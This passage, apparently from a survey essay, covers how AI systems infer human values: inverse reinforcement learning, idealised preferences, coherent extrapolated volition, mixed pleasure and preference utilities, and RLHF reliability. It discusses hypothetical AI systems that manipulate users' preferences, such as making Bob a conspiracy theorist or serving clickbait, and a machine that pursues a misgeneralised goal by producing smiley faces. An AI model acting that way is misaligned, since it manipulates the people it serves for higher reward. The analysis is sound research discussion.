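Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing ingredients "normative assumptions", and point out that people use them all the time when they judge one another. Almost everyone agrees, for example, that people are less rational when drunk, although drinking can also relieve an irrational fear of parties.

A common assumption in inverse reinforcement learning is that people choose better options more often, but not always. If U(a) is the value of option a, the probability of choosing it is:

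P(a) = e^U(a) / Σ e^U(b)

The sum runs over all the options b. If tea is 1 unit better than a walk, the woman chooses tea 73 per cent of the time. This rules out −R, because she can't prefer the option she chooses less often. The frequency of her random mistakes also shows how far apart the options are, whereas if she never made a mistake, her choices would reveal only a ranking.

The formula fails when mistakes follow a pattern. In the cold-water experiment, 22 of 32 students chose the long trial, which had more pain. Under this formula, the long trial must have been better by ln(22/10), or about 0.8 units. Testing more students would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

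*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes improving such models either by adding known human errors by hand or by trying to learn the pattern of errors from data. Adding the peak–end rule by hand would correct the mistake about cold water, but might introduce a new one about small presents, where the rule failed. Learning the pattern from data requires some cases in which we already know what people wanted.

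*Human irrationality* (2021) examines how much a robot loses by treating an irrational person as rational, and whether some kinds of irrationality would leave her wishes unclear even to a robot that understood her errors. Researchers have known that several reward functions can fit the same behaviour since Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the first formal paper on inferring rewards from behaviour in 2000. But *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that little research has yet examined how wrong a model of behaviour can be before the inferred rewards become useless.

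### What would she want if she knew more?

People extend their instinctive likes and dislikes to new cases without thinking, and sometimes do it badly. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi gives the example of someone who has good reason to resent a bad teacher and years later resents a stranger with the same accent. One remedy is to extend the preferences she would have after correcting such mistakes, rather than her actual ones.

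Harsanyi defined a person's informed preferences as the ones he would have if he knew all the relevant facts and made full use of them. For example, a patient with pneumonia might ask for medicine B, which won't help, because he wrongly believes it is better than medicine A. His informed preference would be for A. Informed preferences need not favour pleasure. When Freud was dying in great pain, he refused strong painkillers because he wanted to be able to think clearly. If he understood what he was refusing, his informed preference was to refuse them, even if V would have been higher with them.

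Harsanyi also excluded preferences he considered spurious, such as a compulsive hand-washer's wish to keep washing. Learning more facts would not necessarily remove that wish, so someone has to judge that it isn't genuine, which is another normative assumption.

In 1979 the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed calling a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly considers the relevant facts. A man who avoids all dogs because one bit him as a child might lose his aversion this way. If he still dislikes dogs afterwards, the dislike counts as rational.

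A fully informed woman wouldn't want to look up the time of a film, because she would already know it, but her actual self may need to. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes Peter Railton's 1986 solution, which is to ask what a person's informed self would want their actual self to want. In Railton's example, Lonnie feels ill and wants milk, but an informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear liquids, which would help him.

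Railton thought that experience could move a person's wants towards their real interests. If Lonnie happens to drink clear liquids and feels better, he may start to want them the next time he is ill. That process works for common illnesses, but it can't correct our wants about something that nobody has tried.

Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, considers David, who is miserable in a foreign city and doesn't know about a music festival nearby. Would an informed David want him to go? If we answer yes because music is good for David, we have assumed what the theory was supposed to explain. If we answer yes because he already loves music, his good depends on his present desires after all. And if only the informed David has learned to love music, it isn't clear why that gives the actual David, who feels nothing when he hears it, a reason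 to go. The last difficulty is the most serious for extrapolation, because the further we idealise someone, the more their tastes may differ from their original ones.

An idealised person may also give more than one answer. The philosopher David Sobel argued in 1994 that a person's informed self at 30 might give different advice from her informed self at 60. He also argued that some lives can be judged only by living them, and that living one may prevent her from judging another fairly. A nun and a rock musician may each need years to understand their own life, and anyone who tried both lives would come to the second already shaped by the first. Sobel added that an idealised self, used to far greater abilities, might think her actual self's life hardly worth living, much as we might dread a severe brain injury.

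One response is to imagine a parliament of idealised selves who vote and make trades. This gives a single decision, but the decision depends on who gets a seat, and no member has lived every life. *On the limits of idealized values* distinguishes two possibilities. An idealised self might be better at recognising what is valuable regardless of her attitudes, or her attitudes might be what makes it valuable. A badly chosen parliament can be wrong in the first case, but in the second there is no right answer until we decide how to choose its members.

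### Machines that value happiness

In 2001 the American computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed giving intelligent machines a hedonic goal. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what these machines had learned into more powerful ones, which would receive rewards when people were happy and penalties when people were unhappy.

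Yudkowsky warned in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) that a machine trained to make people smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a machine that capable would recognise human expressions better than people do, and wouldn't mistake a tiny smiley face for a happy person. But a machine can distinguish the two and still produce the faces. "Make people happy" and "produce things shaped like smiles" might earn the same rewards throughout its training, just as f and g give nearly the same values up to 3 units. Greater intelligence would make the machine better at achieving whichever goal it had learned.

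Hibbard later revised his proposal in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014). He suggested that a machine should first learn a model of the world and then use it to judge future outcomes from the perspective of people at another time, such as the present. Such a machine would gain nothing by altering people to make them easier to please.

Yudkowsky proposed a different goal, the "coherent extrapolated volition" of humankind. This is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had developed further together and were more like the people they wish to be, as far as their wishes would then agree. In the simplest case, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so his volition is for box B. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting others, but his real motive is hatred. Fred believes hatred never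 justifies killing, and he would be horrified by his decision if his hatred faded. Yudkowsky would therefore not count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

The proposal includes safeguards against extrapolating too far. Yudkowsky used "distance" for how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as they are now, "spread" for how unpredictable the wish is, and "muddle" for how far it contradicts itself. All three should reduce the weight given to a wish, and should do so more for demands for action than for warnings. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thought this was a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason not to let anyone destroy the cheesecakes we have. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the machine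 should stop or ask its programmers.

These rules are a sensible response to the problem of f and g, because they make the machine more cautious the further it moves from what people have wanted. But they set a goal without giving a method for reaching it. To work out that Fred wants the diamond, the machine has to separate his wants from his beliefs and mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that his behaviour doesn't determine how to separate them. Yudkowsky also allowed a strong, settled wish of 10 per cent of humanity to outweigh a weak, muddled one of 60 per cent. That requires comparing the strength of different people's wishes, which Robbins thought science could not do.

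### Mixing pleasure and preference

Stuart Armstrong has also suggested a compromise for designers who can't decide whether a machine should serve people's pleasure or their preferences. If U_h measures pleasure and U_p measures how far people get what they prefer, the machine could maximise:

U = qU_p + (1 − q)U_h

Armstrong thinks any q between about 5 and 95 per cent would produce an acceptable future, although these futures might differ enormously. People might be happy but have no say in their lives if q is close to 0, or get everything they chose and be miserable if it is close to 1.

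Critics have asked how it could be a disaster for people to get what they really prefer. Armstrong replies that he means preference in a simple sense, on which anything a person chooses or agrees to is fine. A man with depression, for example, might be miserable and still refuse to change. Another critic sees no need for a separate pleasure term, since people's preferences already include pleasure. That is convincing if U_p includes everything a person would want on reflection, but Armstrong's formula is for a designer who doesn't have such a function.

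The formula also may not preserve both parts. Suppose a machine has 100 units of resources to divide between them, and q is 95 per cent:

| How each part's value grows with resources | Units for preferences | Units for pleasure |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 100 | 0 |
| As the square root | 99.7 | 0.3 |
| As the logarithm | 95 | 5 |

If value grows in proportion to resources, every unit does more good when it goes to preferences, so pleasure gets nothing despite its weight of 5 per cent. If value grows logarithmically, pleasure gets exactly 5 per cent of the resources. So whether Armstrong's range is safe depends on the shape of U_p and U_h when resources are vast, and we can learn little about that from familiar choices.

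The weights also mean nothing until the two parts have a common scale. Stretching each part to run from 0 to 1 can make a serious loss of pleasure look small. If the worst pain is −1,000 and the greatest pleasure is 10, going from great happiness at 10 to steady mild misery at −5 lowers the pleasure score by only 15/1,010, or about 1.5 per cent of the scale. With q at 50 per cent, the machine would accept that misery for everyone in return for a 2 per cent gain in preferences. Armstrong has considered replacing the weighted sum with a rule that gives priority to whichever part is doing worse. This would protect both parts better, but we would still need a common scale to tell which part was doing worse.

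### When the machine changes the person

The discussion so far has assumed that a person's preferences stay fixed while others infer them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when preferences change, perhaps because of the AI system that serves them. In one example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order some. Should the assistant follow her earlier request or her later one?

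The most obvious rule is to judge each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment and add up the results. This is close to V, which counts each moment's pleasure as the person feels it. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he hates now but would love once he believed them. The first day is worth −100 to him and each later day is worth 100, for a total of 800 over ten days. If leaving him alone is worth 0, then under this rule the system should turn him into a conspiracy theorist. They also prove a more general result for people who can change only once, and only through the system's influence: if the change allows a higher average reward in the long run, a system that plans far enough ahead will always bring it about.

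Planning less far ahead doesn't solve the problem. A system that plans only one step ahead may choose clickbait that gets immediate clicks, without accounting for the trust this will later lose.

Another rule judges everything by the person's original preferences, much as Hibbard's revision does. Harsanyi also relied on informed present preferences to answer Brandt's objection that desires change over time. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy, but he will hate it if he becomes one. A system that follows his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, however much he later wants to stop. The same rule would keep Bob a conspiracy theorist if he was already one when the system first learned his preferences.

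Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and find that each either encourages influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be much use. They place coherent extrapolated volition among the rules that treat one set of preferences as the correct one. Such a rule works well if someone chooses the right set, but their mathematics doesn't identify it. Their most cautious rule allows an action plan only if every self the person could become would think it at least as good as doing nothing. That means leaving Bob alone. The rule would also prevent a teacher from changing a pupil's tastes if even one of the pupil's possible selves objected.

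V gives a definite answer in these cases. Any change in a person that adds enough pleasure raises V, including changes she would now find horrifying. A hedonist may accept this, since people already change as they grow up and get used to new circumstances. Anyone who thinks Bob's present objection should count needs something besides h.

### What current methods assume

A standard way to train chatbots is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare or rate a model's answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their judgements. They then adjust the chatbot to get high scores from the reward model. When people compare two answers, developers usually assume that the choices are noisy, and that people pick the better answer more reliably when the difference in value is bigger.

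Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that this method assumes that people have preferences about the answers and that the task measures them. They think this assumption is often reasonable when one answer is clearly better, but much less so when people must judge whether an answer is harmful or politically neutral. In one dataset, one person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. No function can assign that exchange one correct value for this person, who most likely had no real opinion of it.

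Wording also affects people's judgements. In a second dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found pairs of requests that meant the same thing, and compared how harmful the same person rated each one. The two ratings were within 15 points 71 per cent of the time, but more than 30 points apart 17 per cent of the time. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of the requests, because consistent raters tended to see more harm. That tendency may partly come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also say that nobody yet knows whether removing the least consistent raters would produce better models.

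Consistent, sincere ratings aren't enough either, because people may interpret the same word differently. If one person always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean comforting, a reward model trained on the average of their ratings may measure neither quality.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether people notice when someone reverses their choices. Fifty people chose the better of two chatbot answers and then explained why. Four times per person, the page asking for an explanation presented the rejected answer as the chosen one. Participants missed 91 per cent of these swaps, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected answer. This evidence is limited, because a person can prefer one unfamiliar text while reading it and forget a minute later which one it was. Still, it suggests that many of these preferences were too slight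 to reliably predict what people would want in new situations.

Wu also deliberately reversed some of the choices in the data before training reward models on them. In the smaller of two models, reversing about 16 per cent of the choices halved the average difference in score between better and worse answers. Shrinking every difference in the same proportion would have changed only the unit, but reversing just 10 per cent of the choices changed which answer the model scored higher in 11 per cent of cases, while its accuracy on the usual test fell by less than one percentage point. When half the choices were reversed, the answer the model scored highest out of 64 was no better than one picked at random, as judged by a model trained on the original data. The top score given by the model trained on reversed choices still rose steadily as the number of answers increased.
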